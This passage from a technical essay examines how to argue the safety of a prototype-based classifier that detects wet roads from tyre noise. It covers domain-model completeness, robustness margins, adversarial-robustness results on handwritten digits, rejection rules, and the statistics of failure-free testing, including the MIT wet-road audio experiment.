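Deciding which anomalies to investigate also takes some judgement. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) proposes a statistical rule. Engineers model the known conditions and set a limit that only a small share of scenes should exceed by chance. If more scenes exceed it, they assume that an unlisted triggering condition is responsible. If the expected share is 5 per cent, about 10 of 200 scenes should exceed the limit by chance, and 30 would be a reason to search for a cause.

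Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß, who also co-wrote the tyre-noise paper, later worked on this search in *AI for Safety* (2023). They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that people can inspect, and examined the groups into which it sorted the data. They then checked the input properties, the data and the model in turn to narrow down the cause of a weakness. In their case study, they found that fog density was missing from the inputs.

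This work cannot prove that a domain model is complete. Inspecting the model does not reveal a property that is missing from it, and a field test without anomalies shows only that the cars did not meet a harmful missing property on those roads. New tyres and road surfaces also appear after the tests have ended. In formal terms, Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, treats a learned component as safe if its output meets the stated guarantees for every input that meets the stated assumptions. Nobody can check every input in a realistic system, so engineers have to infer this from a sample. They can instead try to show that the guarantees hold for a large enough share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, but for complex systems they never know those frequencies exactly.

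How much a gap matters therefore depends on which conditions fall in it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that triggering conditions may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many rare conditions together account for a substantial share of the risk. Finding enough of them could cost more than any developer can afford. The warning concerns self-driving cars, whose surroundings are far less constrained than the inside of a wheel housing. The tail is probably shorter for tyre noise, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

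The safe state offers some protection when an unlisted condition produces a strange sound. The dangerous case is an unlisted condition that makes a wet road sound like an ordinary dry one.

### How fine-grained must the model be?

Burton and colleagues left open how much detail the domain model needs. If "asphalt" is a single value, averaging the results over all asphalt can hide a problem that occurs only on porous asphalt. But if the model distinguishes fifty kinds, most of them will have few recordings or none. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to justify how they divide a continuous property such as temperature into steps, but give no rule for choosing the steps.

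Padusinski and colleagues start from known weaknesses. They collected seven kinds of recognition failure in machine vision and arranged the environment into seven levels of detail, which testers can use to tell where each failure might arise. For tyre noise, this would mean subdividing asphalt if a physical reason or a failed test suggests that its texture matters. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it depends on already knowing the weaknesses.

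*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) offers a more exact criterion. It divides the space of possible inputs into cells smaller than the shortest distance between two inputs with different correct answers, so each cell should need only one correct answer. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies an earlier version of this method to points on a square that could stand for red and green traffic lights. The shortest distance between points of different classes was 0.004013, so the paper uses a cell size of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 cells.

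This method would be hard to apply to the tyre-noise classifier. With six input numbers instead of two, the same division would produce about 244 trillion cells. The method also assumes a gap between the classes, but a barely damp road may sound exactly like a dry one. And because it divides the sounds, engineers can't use it directly to decide how many tyre widths or kinds of asphalt to list.

Dividing road conditions into more detailed states can increase the share of driving for which the developers have too few examples. *Blind-Spot Mass*, a recent preprint by Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), estimates the share of operation that falls into states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. For states with no examples, it uses the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of states seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 1,000 independent field recordings contained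 80 states that occurred only once, about 8 per cent of future driving would fall into states missing from the recordings. If the engineers then distinguished more kinds of asphalt and the number of states seen only once rose to 200, the estimate would be 20 per cent.

Thinly covered road states can account for most of the overall error rate. Suppose they make up 20 per cent of driving on roads that are not dry, and the classifier wrongly reports dry in 5 per cent of cases there but in 0.1 per cent elsewhere. The overall rate is then 1.08 per cent, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the thinly covered states.

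Pal and colleagues tried their measure on motion data from wearable sensors. In one public data set, they split 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the share of operation in thinly covered states rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of operation fell into states with fewer than five examples. They obtained a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. These figures partly reflect the chosen division, since almost any data set looks sparse when divided finely enough. They also leave out states that never appeared, because they come from observed frequencies rather than the Good–Turing formula.

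The measure shows how much more data a finer model would need, but not whether the classifier needs one. For tyre noise, the recordings would also have to represent normal driving. Thousands of samples from one journey on the same tyres would not count as independent.

Engineers can also derive the model from operating data instead of an expert's list. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a mathematical method meant to capture dependencies between parameters that a manual description may miss. For example, a model built from real journeys should exclude snow at 35 °C, which a list of separate ranges would allow. For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) proposes a systematic way to record each parameter and classify the data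 that a learned component may receive in operation. Both approaches would make the experts' choices easier to check. However, a model built from data can include only what was measured, so if the cars do not record tread depth, no analysis of their journeys will show which tread depths the tests have missed.

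## Does a simple learning algorithm make the argument easier?

No team can test every combination of tyre, road and weather, so the argument for the classifier must also cover sounds between the tested ones. This is easier if engineers can calculate how a small change in a sound affects the output. Burton and colleagues count the ability to do this among the main advantages of their learning algorithm, Adaptive Generalised Learning Vector Quantisation (AGLVQ). It belongs to a family of methods that store a few typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and classify a new input by its distance from them.

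### From recordings to a decision

Burton and colleagues do not publish the features that their classifier compares, but they may resemble those in *Machine learning algorithms for wet road surface detection*. That paper describes a method that splits the noise from a microphone on a car into octave bands and calculates features from them. The highest frequency in each band is twice the lowest. If a system measured the loudness in eight such bands, each moment of tyre noise would become a list of eight numbers. Engineers can treat this list as a point in eight-dimensional space, where similar sounds lie close together. The Euclidean distance between two points is the length of the straight line between them, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

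During training, the algorithm places prototypes for both classes in this space, with only one for dry roads. The rule for placing them comes from the basic method, which Sato and Yamada (1995), in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, tested on printed Chinese characters. For every training example they calculate

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class. The value always lies between −1 and +1, and it is negative when the example is closer to the correct prototype. Suppose a recording from a damp road is 1 away from the not-dry prototype and 3 away from the dry one. Then μ is (1 − 3)/(1 + 3), or −0.5. If the distances are 2.9 and 3.1, μ is only about −0.03, so the classification is still correct but barely. Dividing by the sum makes the measure relative: distances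 of 10 and 12 also differ by 2, but they give only −0.09.

Training adjusts the prototypes to make μ as low as possible over all the examples. Each step pulls the nearest correct prototype towards an example and pushes the nearest wrong one away. Sato and Yamada gave most weight to examples near the boundary between classes, since these determine where the boundary should run.

The relative strength of the pull and push affects whether the prototypes settle. When an example is twice as far from the wrong prototype as from the correct one, Sato and Yamada's method pulls the correct prototype twice as strongly as it pushes the wrong one away. An older version of learning vector quantisation pushed twice as strongly as it pulled in the same case, and its prototypes could drift apart indefinitely. The older version misclassified 0.11 per cent of the Chinese characters, and the new one misclassified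 0.05 per cent.

AGLVQ adds a threshold and a polynomial. The threshold is the largest distance from the dry prototype at which the classifier still labels a sound dry, so the dry sounds form a ball around the prototype. The polynomial moves the dry prototype to suit the current driving context. It is a formula made of powers of its inputs, such as *a* + *bv* + *cv*² for an input *v*, with coefficients fitted to the data. Burton and colleagues do not specify the context inputs, but speed is an obvious candidate because a dry road sounds different at 50 and at 150 km/h.

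At run time the classifier then works as follows:

1. It extracts the features from the current sound.
2. It uses the polynomial to calculate where the dry prototype should be in the current context.
3. It measures the Euclidean distance between the two points.
4. It reports dry if the distance is within the threshold, and otherwise not dry.

The basic method has no such threshold and chooses the class of the nearest prototype. Suppose an unfamiliar sound is 50 away from the dry prototype and 60 away from the not-dry one, while typical dry sounds are within 2 of the dry prototype. The basic method would classify the sound as dry, although it resembles neither class. The threshold rule would classify it as not dry, which is the safe answer.

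### How far can a sound change before the answer does?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recording from a damp road is at distance 2.6 from the dry prototype, and that the threshold is 2.0. The classifier correctly reports not dry. The triangle inequality, which states that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, shows how much the features would have to change before it could report dry. If *x* is the recording, *x′* the changed recording and *w* the dry prototype, then

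d(*x*, *w*) ≤ d(*x*, *x′*) + d(*x′*, *w*), and so d(*x′*, *w*) ≥ 2.6 − d(*x*, *x′*).

Any change smaller than 0.6 leaves the recording more than 2.0 from the prototype, so the answer stays "not dry" whichever combination of features changes. With eight features, all of them could change by 0.21 at once, or a single one could change by almost 0.6. The recording's margin is exactly 0.6, because a change of that size straight towards the prototype brings the recording to the threshold.

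The calculation assumes that the prototype does not move. If the polynomial moves it 0.4 towards the recording, the distance falls to 2.2 and only 0.2 of the margin remains. A safe estimate of the margin is therefore the distance to the unadapted prototype, minus the threshold, minus the largest shift the polynomial can produce.

That largest shift needs attention because polynomials can grow quickly outside the range of the data they were fitted to. Suppose the training recordings cover speeds from 30 to 130 km/h, and the fitted shift is 0.4 × ((*v* − 80)/50)², where *v* is the speed in km/h. The shift is at most 0.4 within this range. At 180 km/h it is 1.6, which would bring the damp recording within 1.0 of the prototype if the shift pointed towards it, and the classifier would report dry. Engineers can prevent this by capping the shift, or by marking the output as invalid when the context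 lies outside the training range.

The margin also applies to the features, not the sound. If the features are loudness values in decibels, a disturbance that doubles the sound power in a quiet band raises that band's feature by 3. In a band with a hundred times the power, the same disturbance raises the feature by 0.04. A margin of 0.6 in the quiet band corresponds to a power increase of about 15 per cent, which faint wind noise might produce. To obtain a margin for the sound, the engineers would have to calculate how much the feature extraction can magnify a disturbance.

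Burton and colleagues claim that, unlike with neural networks, small changes cannot be amplified into drastic changes in the output anywhere in the feature space. The triangle inequality proves this for the comparison with a fixed prototype, since the distance can never change by more than the features do. The proof does not cover the feature extraction or the polynomial. The decision also changes abruptly at the threshold, so a sound at distance 1.99 is classified as dry but one at 2.01 is not.

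A margin is also not evidence that a classification is correct. If a damp recording lies at 1.8, the classifier wrongly labels it dry, and that label is stable against changes of up to 0.2. The margin helps with recordings the team has tested and sounds close to them, but nobody can use it to infer how an untested kind of road will sound.

### Handwritten digits as a test of robustness

Researchers had often described learning vector quantisation as robust before anyone tested the claim thoroughly. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) did so in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, using a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained each model on 60,000 images and tested it on another 10,000. They then ran nine attacks, which are procedures that search for a small change to an image that makes a model misclassify it.

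The table gives the smallest change the attacks found for the median test image, measured as the Euclidean (L2) distance between images. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.5 is the same as changing every pixel by about 5 per cent of the range from black to white.

| Model | Prototypes per class | Accuracy | Median smallest change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | none | 99% | 1.5 |
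| Basic method | 1 | 83% | 1.5 |
| Basic method | 128 | 95% | 2.1 |
| Variant with learned metric | 1 | 88% | 0.5 |
| Variant with learned metric | 49 | 93% | 0.6 |
| Variant with flat surfaces as prototypes | 1 | 95% | 2.1 |
| Variant with flat surfaces as prototypes | 10 | 97% | 2.2 |

With one prototype per class, the basic method was much less accurate than the neural network and, by this measure, no more robust. The comparison is slightly unfair to the basic method, because Saralajew and colleagues counted a misclassified image as needing a change of zero. That applied to 17 per cent of images for the basic method and 1 per cent for the network, so the basic method was somewhat more robust on the digits it classified correctly than the equal medians suggest. Even so, simplicity alone clearly did not make it much more robust than the network.

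More prototypes improved both accuracy and robustness. So did replacing each prototype point with a flat surface, which lets the model treat common variations of a digit as equally typical. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

The variant with a learned metric did worst. During training, it stretches and compresses the feature space so that distances reflect the features that separate the classes. This made it more accurate than the basic method with one prototype per class, but stretching magnifies small changes. If a metric multiplies one feature by 5, a change of 0.12 in that feature can eliminate a margin of 0.6 in the stretched space. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that training must maximise the margin in the space where the disturbance occurs.

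The 2021 classifier measures ordinary Euclidean distance between features, so the poor result for the learned metric doesn't apply to it directly. But its feature extraction, like the learned stretching, affects how differences in sound become distances. A team that chooses features mainly for how well they separate dry from wet roads could run into the same problem.

Robustness also depends on the type of disturbance. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a neural network that other researchers had trained on deliberately manipulated images. When the attacks limited the largest change to any single pixel, this network withstood a median change of 0.38, against 0.11 for the basic method with one prototype. When the attacks changed as few pixels as possible, fooling the network took 4 pixels and fooling the basic method took 22. A tyre-noise team would therefore have to decide which disturbances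 to expect, such as a slight rise in every frequency band or a loud whistle in one.

None of these figures apply to tyre noise. The digit models chose among ten classes by finding the nearest prototype and worked directly on hundreds of pixels, whereas the 2021 classifier chooses between two classes using a threshold and features that engineers designed. Deliberate manipulation is also a minor concern inside a wheel housing compared with wind, wear and rain. Burton and colleagues suggest that their classifier may be less susceptible to such attacks, but did not investigate this. The digit results still show that simplicity does not guarantee that a prototype-based classifier is robust.

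### Calculating the margin instead of searching for it

An attack can show that a change of a certain size fools a model, but it can't show that smaller changes are safe, because a better attack may find one that works. For prototype-based models, engineers can calculate a size below which no change can fool the model. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) proved such a bound for the nearest-prototype rule in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*. Their experiments do not involve tyre noise.

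The bound is half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest prototype of the chosen class and its distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The difference is halved because one change can move an input away from the first prototype and towards the second at the same time. For distances of 2.0 and 3.2, the difference is 1.2, so a change of less than 0.6 cannot reduce it to zero. The threshold rule needs no halving because it compares the distance to a single prototype, the dry one, with a fixed threshold.

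This calculation takes one more arithmetic operation once the classifier has measured the distances. One method that Saralajew and colleagues used for comparison needs at least 749 passes through a neural network to certify one digit. However, the calculation requires true distances. Training often uses squared distances because they are quicker to compute, but these do not obey the triangle inequality. In the damp-road example, the squared distance is 6.76 and the squared threshold is 4, but their difference of 2.76 is not a margin.

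Developers can apply the bound to a whole test set by counting the inputs that the model misclassifies or that have too small a margin. The basic method classified about 96 per cent of the unchanged digits correctly, but Saralajew and colleagues could guarantee correct classification for only 34.4 per cent of the digits under changes of up to 1.58.

Much of this apparent weakness came from the bound. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, calculated the exact smallest change that would alter the classification for the same kind of model and found that 67.1 per cent of the digits were safe. The simple bound can be very cautious. Suppose, for example, that an input is 4 from its own prototype and 5 from the other, and the prototypes are 3 apart, so the three points form a right-angled triangle. The simple bound is 0.5, but the boundary halfway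 between the prototypes is 1.5 from the input. When Voráček and Hein trained a model to maximise a sharper bound, 73.0 per cent of the digits were safe.

The tyre-noise classifier avoids this difficulty because it has only one dry prototype, so the margin under the threshold rule is exact as long as the features can take any value. The team could subtract the threshold and the largest prototype shift from each not-dry recording's distance to the prototype, then report what share of these recordings would still be classified as not dry under any feature change up to, say, 0.3. Burton and colleagues don't publish this figure. They argue for robustness from the algorithm's properties and from simulations with added noise.

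The digit studies also suggest that such simple distances have limits. Saralajew and colleagues' basic method misclassified about half of the images in a collection of small colour photographs. Voráček and Hein did much better on the photographs by measuring distances between the outputs of a neural network, but their guarantee then applied to those distances and offered little protection against ordinary pixel changes.

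### One prototype for every dry road

Burton and colleagues found that their classifier generalised poorly. Dry roads do not all sound alike, and one prototype has to represent them all. Suppose that, in a certain context, dry smooth asphalt lies at 0.8 from the prototype, dry porous asphalt at 2.4, and a damp road with worn tyres at 2.2. With a threshold of 2.0, the classifier reports the porous asphalt as not dry. Raising the threshold to 2.5 corrects this error but produces a false dry on the damp road, as would any threshold high enough to accept the porous asphalt, because the damp road lies closer to the prototype.

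The context polynomial only reduced this problem, and Burton and colleagues considered it insufficient for completely new kinds of road surface. A new dry surface will probably cause only a false not-dry, but that gives developers a reason to raise the threshold if they want the function to recognise more dry roads. A second dry prototype for porous asphalt, with a smaller threshold, might be a better solution. The margin would still be easy to calculate, since a not-dry sound must stay outside two balls instead of one. But each new ball adds a region where the function could mistake a damp road for a dry one, and the team would need recordings to rule that out. More complex models that follow the sound over time can recognise road conditions more accurately, but they lack this simple geometry.

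In certain situations, the polynomial also moved the dry prototype slightly towards the region of not-dry sounds, which increased the risk of a false dry. If the classifier adapts the prototype to the same vehicle speed for every microphone, the shift reduces the margin of all the readings together, so requiring several readings to agree may not help.

### When should the classifier withhold an answer?

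Another weakness is that the classifier has no proper measure of uncertainty, because it produces a distance rather than a probability. Suppose wrongly reporting dry is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly reporting not dry. The classifier should then report dry only if the probability that the road is not dry is below about 0.1 per cent. Deriving this probability from a distance of 1.7 requires knowing how often dry and not-dry roads produce sounds at that distance.

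Burton and colleagues propose estimating the uncertainty of each classification at run time and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, but they report no results for either remedy. For the first, they cite *Efficient rejection strategies for prototype-based classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2015), which concerns classifiers that can reject an input instead of assigning it to a class.

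The idea of rejecting ambiguous inputs is as old as the basic method. Sato and Yamada noted that their classifier would have recognised all the remaining Chinese characters correctly if it had rejected the 0.08 per cent for which the two nearest classes were almost equally close. Saralajew and colleagues later used the margin for the same purpose. Rejecting every input whose margin is below a chosen size guarantees that the classifier catches every manipulation up to that size. In their experiment with digits, this also rejected about 20 per cent of the ordinary images. Some of these rejections were understandable, because many of the rejected nines were close to a prototype of a four.

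For the tyre-noise classifier, lowering the threshold is a simpler way to get the same effect as rejection by margin. Withholding the answer "dry" whenever a sound is within 0.3 of the threshold has the same effect on the chassis as lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.7. A rejection rule is worth adding only if it uses information that the distance to the dry prototype does not contain.

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2014), in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, compared several measures of uncertainty on five data sets. They distinguished ambiguous inputs, which lie between classes, from outliers, which lie far from everything the model has learned. The distance to the nearest prototype, the only measure Burton and colleagues had, performed poorly on all five data sets when used alone, possibly because these contained few outliers. A relative measure, −μ calculated for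 the two nearest classes, did about as well as the theoretically best rule on artificial data for which that rule was known.

The relative measure would be useful for tyre noise because it also depends on the distance to the not-dry prototype. Suppose two sounds are both 1.9 from the dry prototype, but the first is 3.5 from the not-dry prototype and the second is 6. The relative measure is (3.5 − 1.9)/(3.5 + 1.9), or about 0.30, for the first sound and about 0.52 for the second. A limit of 0.4 rejects only the first sound, which is on the side facing the not-dry prototype, where an error is more likely. A distance threshold low enough to reject the first sound would also reject the second.

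Developers can also set a separate limit for each prototype. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015) found in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* that such local limits help simple prototype-based models in particular. With a single dry prototype there is nothing to vary, but local limits would matter if the team gave porous asphalt its own prototype.

More specifically, Burton and colleagues criticize the Euclidean distance for not fully accounting for the relations between features. For example, the loudness of a low and a high frequency band might usually rise and fall together on dry roads. If one sound is 1.2 above the prototype in both bands, and another is 1.2 above it in one band and 1.2 below it in the other, both are at distance 1.7. The classifier therefore classifies both as dry, although the second pattern hardly ever occurs on a dry road.

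A distance that accounts for the correlation can separate the two sounds. If the features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the space to fit the spread of the data, is about 1.2 for the first sound and 5.4 for the second. But it also magnifies changes in the unusual direction about 3.2 times, much as the learned metric did with the digits, so replacing the Euclidean distance with it would weaken the margin. The team could instead keep the Euclidean test, add the Mahalanobis test, and report "dry" only if both agree. Because the added test can only prevent a "dry" answer, every existing margin against a false "dry" would stay intact, although the test would also reject some dry roads.

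The threshold rule already handles out-of-distribution inputs that lie far from the dry prototype. A separate detector could catch unusual patterns inside the ball, like the mismatched bands above, or context values outside the training range. If an unfamiliar wet surface produced the same features as a dry road, only another sensor or better features could tell the two apart.

### What can experts learn from looking at a prototype?

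The learned prototypes have the same form as the processed audio signals, so engineers can compare them directly with recordings. Burton and colleagues had experts confirm that the prototypes matched known properties of dry and not-dry sounds. This kind of evidence would be hard to get from a neural network.

Such an inspection can expose a serious mistake. If most of the dry recordings came from one car with a noisy fan, the dry prototype might contain the fan's frequency. The classifier could still pass its tests if the test recordings came from the same car, but an acoustics expert might notice the unexplained peak. An expert might also notice if the dry prototype had strong high frequencies, which are typical of spray.

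However, a plausible prototype reveals little about the error rate, because a false dry is most likely at the edge of the ball and the prototype is its centre. If two classifiers share a prototype but have thresholds of 2.0 and 3.0, an expert who examines only the prototype cannot tell them apart, although the second accepts many more sounds as dry. The expert would learn more from the not-dry recordings that come closest to the threshold and from the most extreme positions to which the polynomial can move the prototype. Burton and colleagues do report that the matching rule and the polynomial were simple enough for a detailed analysis of the decision space, which revealed potential error patterns. Such an analysis can find faults like the drift towards not-dry sounds.

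The training rule also does not guarantee that a prototype will be typical of its class. It rewards good separation between classes, and nearby examples of the other class can push a prototype away from the middle of its own. Saralajew and colleagues allowed prototypes to leave the range of possible pixel values in their 2019 experiments, and warned that the results might not be interpretable. Keeping the prototypes within the range reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. A tyre-noise team could restrict its prototypes similarly, so that the dry prototype remains a sound that a tyre can make.

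The experts' judgement is also hard to assess without knowing how they reached it. Someone who expects a dry-road spectrum may see one in any reasonable curve. Burton and colleagues do not describe criteria that would have led the experts to reject a prototype. A simple check would mix in prototypes from deliberately faulty training, for instance with some damp recordings labelled as dry, and record how often the experts pick them out. If they cannot, their approval of the real prototype should count for little in the assurance case.

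## How much testing is enough?

Expert approval of a prototype does not give an error rate, so Burton and colleagues also had to test the trained classifier. They set themselves four objectives:

- **Confirm the assumptions.** The team compared field data with the operating conditions they had assumed, for example, and checked how noise in the signal affects the classifier.
- **Test known triggering conditions.** The team evaluated the classifier under the conditions they already knew to be difficult.
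- **Search for unknown triggering conditions.** The team had to check that their model of road conditions was broad enough and that they had considered every relevant use of the car.
- **Check resilience to the conditions that remain unknown.** When the classifier receives a sound that nobody anticipated, it must give a valid answer or none at all.

They used four methods to collect the evidence, and each has a gap that another method has to fill.

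| Method | What the team did | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Studied the algorithm's properties and had experts inspect the prototypes | How often errors occur on real roads |
| Simulation | Ran the classifier on recorded and synthetic sound, with added noise | Whether the synthetic sound resembles real roads |
| Structured tests | Tested the properties in the domain model and the difficult cases | How common each condition is in normal driving |
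| Field tests | Drove on test tracks and public roads | How the classifier handles rare conditions the cars did not meet |

Resilience is the hardest objective to test, because a tester cannot list conditions that nobody has thought of. A partial substitute is to hide a known condition from the developers. For example, if they trained and tuned the classifier without any recordings from porous asphalt, its performance on wet porous asphalt would give some idea of how it handles unforeseen conditions. Burton and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

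The team had already analysed, simulated and tested the earlier QM version, and they could assign some of this evidence to one of the four objectives. Because the earlier work had not been aimed at these objectives, they also found gaps and had to add tests and documentation. They do not specify which evidence they reused. Old recordings are probably the easiest to reuse, as long as the microphones have not changed and somebody noted the tyres and the road surface. An old pass mark is less useful, because an error rate that was harmless within tight limits on the chassis function may be dangerous once the engineers loosen those limits.

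### The missing number

The failure-rate targets in ISO 26262 apply only to random hardware faults, so the team had no target for how often the classifier could mistake a damp road for a dry one when the hardware was working. Burton and colleagues observe that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can evaluate software qualitatively. They also note that ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, requires developers to set their own quantitative targets for each function.

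The team chose thresholds for class-wise accuracy, the share of correct answers within each class. Overall accuracy would be a poor criterion here. If 9,000 test recordings come from dry roads and 1,000 from roads that are not dry, a classifier can get 99 per cent of them right and still report dry for 100 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. Class-wise accuracy shows that it is wrong on 10 per cent of the recordings from roads that are not dry. Burton and colleagues give the example of requiring a certain class-wise accuracy on every validation data set, so that a good result on one set cannot make up for a bad one on another. They do not publish the thresholds or the results.

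The team also used class-wise results to choose the distance threshold around the dry prototype, and validated that choice with the available test data. If it used the same recordings for both, the result would look too good. Suppose the team had 999 independent recordings from roads that were not dry, and set the threshold just below the smallest distance among them. The classifier would make no dangerous errors on those recordings. But a new recording from the same conditions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being closer to the prototype than all of them, so the expected rate of false dry is about 1 in 1,000, not zero. The team can avoid this bias by testing on recordings it didn't use to choose the threshold.

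A better-founded target would start from the harm. Dong and colleagues set a tolerable rate for the harmful event, draw a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine to cause it), and work backwards to the failure rate allowed for each component. For the tolerable rate, they point to existing regulatory principles, such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. In their case study of an underwater inspection robot, they propose human divers and remote operators as the benchmark but warn that data on human performance may be lacking. For a chassis function, the obvious benchmark is the same car without the function.

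The calculation for the tyre-noise classifier might look like this, with invented numbers. The manufacturer tolerates one loss of control from this cause per ten million hours on roads that are not dry. Drivers have to swerve or brake hard on such roads once in 1,000 hours. In one of ten such manoeuvres, the dry settings lead to a loss of control that the cautious settings would have prevented. If *q* is the probability that the classifier reports dry at that moment, then

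*q* × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000, and so *q* = 1/1,000.

If drivers had to make such manoeuvres a hundred times as often, *q* would have to be 1 in 100,000. The target therefore depends heavily on facts about drivers and chassis settings that can't be learned by testing the classifier. The calculation also assumes that errors are no more common during these manoeuvres than at other times. This may be wrong, since a sudden change from dry to wet road can surprise the driver while the classifier is still using sound from the dry road.

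### How many tests without an error?

Once there is a target, statistics gives a minimum amount of testing. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier reports dry in one trial on a road that is not dry, and assume that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without an error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the team needs enough trials that a classifier with exactly this rate would pass by luck at most 5 per cent of the time:

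(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and demonstrating a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

Those figures apply only if the classifier makes no errors. If the team accepts one error, they need about 4.7/*p* trials, and if they accept two, about 6.3/*p*. They have to fix the rule in advance, because a team that continues until the result looks good enough will pass a bad classifier more than 5 per cent of the time. If the engineers retrain after an error, they have a different classifier, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

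A low error rate per trial can still mean frequent errors if the classifier answers often. Burton and colleagues do not publish how often their classifier gives an answer, but at one answer per second it would give 3,600 an hour. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean 3.6 wrong answers per hour on roads that are not dry, and a rate of 1 in a million would mean one wrong answer about every 278 hours. At ten answers per second, errors would be ten times as frequent.

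The hourly figure still leaves out how the errors are spread over time. An average of 3.6 wrong seconds per hour could come from isolated seconds that the chassis might hardly respond to, or from one 36-second lapse every ten hours, during which the car might take several wet bends with dry-road settings. A useful target would therefore limit both how often lapses occur and how long they last.

### When 785,826 sounds are only six trips

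The formula relies on the trials being independent, which is easy to assume with sound recordings because they yield so many apparent trials. A well-known experiment on the same task shows the size of the problem. In *Detecting Road Surface Wetness from Audio*, Abdić, Fridman and colleagues (2015) fitted a microphone behind a rear tyre of a Mercedes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They drove each of three routes in the Boston area twice, once during or just after rain and once when the road was dry.

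The recordings produced 785,826 segments of sound, but these came from six trips in one car, and the trips lasted 118 minutes in total. Each segment covers 30 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring segments share two thirds of their sound.

The three wet trips lasted 56 minutes, or about 373,000 segments. If a classifier made no errors on any of these segments, the conclusion would depend almost entirely on what the tester counts as a trial.

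| One trial is | Failure-free trials | Upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One segment | about 373,000 | 0.0008% |
| One trip | 3 | 63% |

With only three trials the approximation 3/*p* does not work, but the exact formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63 per cent. A classifier that failed on more than half of all wet trips could therefore pass this test.

Neither row is quite right. A trip includes different speeds and stretches of road, so it contains more information than a single trial, but far less than 100,000 independent ones. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the total number of segments by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of segments per trip and ρ is the correlation between any two segments from the same trip. Even with a correlation of just 0.01, the 373,000 wet segments provide only as much information as about 300 independent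 ones. Cutting the same trips into ten times as many segments would leave that figure at about 300, while driving ten times as many trips would raise it to about 3,000. The correction applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide for failure-free tests, but it shows that a test team should spend its money on more trips rather than more segments per trip.

More trips in the same car would solve only part of the problem. All six trips used one car and one microphone position in one metropolitan area, so they provide almost no evidence about other tyres or wheel housings.

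For the tyre-noise classifier, a cautious team might pick one random moment from each journey on a road that is not dry and count it as a trial. To support a rate of 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 such journeys, or 1,500 hours if each lasts half an hour. Schmiedel's five Porsches recorded 64 hours on damp or wet roads in half a year of commuting. At that pace, five cars would need about 12 years, but a large manufacturer could afford to run 120 cars and finish in six months. A rate of 1 in a million would take a thousand times as much driving, which no test fleet can provide.

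### What the MIT experiment found

Abdić and colleagues handled their small data set fairly carefully, training and testing on different routes. The earlier method they used for comparison had been trained and tested on the same stretch of road, and its evaluation excluded speeds below 30 km/h and errors caused by pebbles hitting the car. On the MIT recordings, that method reached only 67.4 per cent.

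The best result, 93.2 per cent, came from a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next as it processes a sequence. The best support vector machine, a simpler method that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, reached 78.8 per cent. Each figure is the average of the accuracy on wet roads and the accuracy on dry roads. An average of 93.2 per cent could mean 99 per cent on wet roads and 87.4 per cent on dry ones, or the reverse, and only the first would suit a function where the dangerous error is calling a wet road dry.

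The 93.2 per cent is also the best result from many network configurations, which averaged 86.6 per cent. Choosing the best network by its score on the test trips makes that score somewhat optimistic. This network also analyses the sound backwards in time, so it has to wait for later sound before it can produce a result. But a network that works only forwards reached 92.6 per cent, so a real-time system would lose little.

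Most of the reported errors occurred in a few situations. On one route, all the errors during the wet trip occurred below 2.9 mph (about 5 km/h), and excluding these speeds raised the score to 100 per cent. Such errors matter little for chassis control, because a car moving at walking pace is in no danger of sliding off a bend.

Errors at the start of a trip are more worrying. In two of the three wet trips, the network was wrong more often in the first part of the drive, while the tyres were still dry. These false dry results would probably affect every wheel at the same time, so combining several microphones would not help much. The same two trips also had more errors at the end, when the car entered a fairly dry car park. Abdić and colleagues had labelled both trips as wet throughout, so some of the apparent errors there may have been correct answers.

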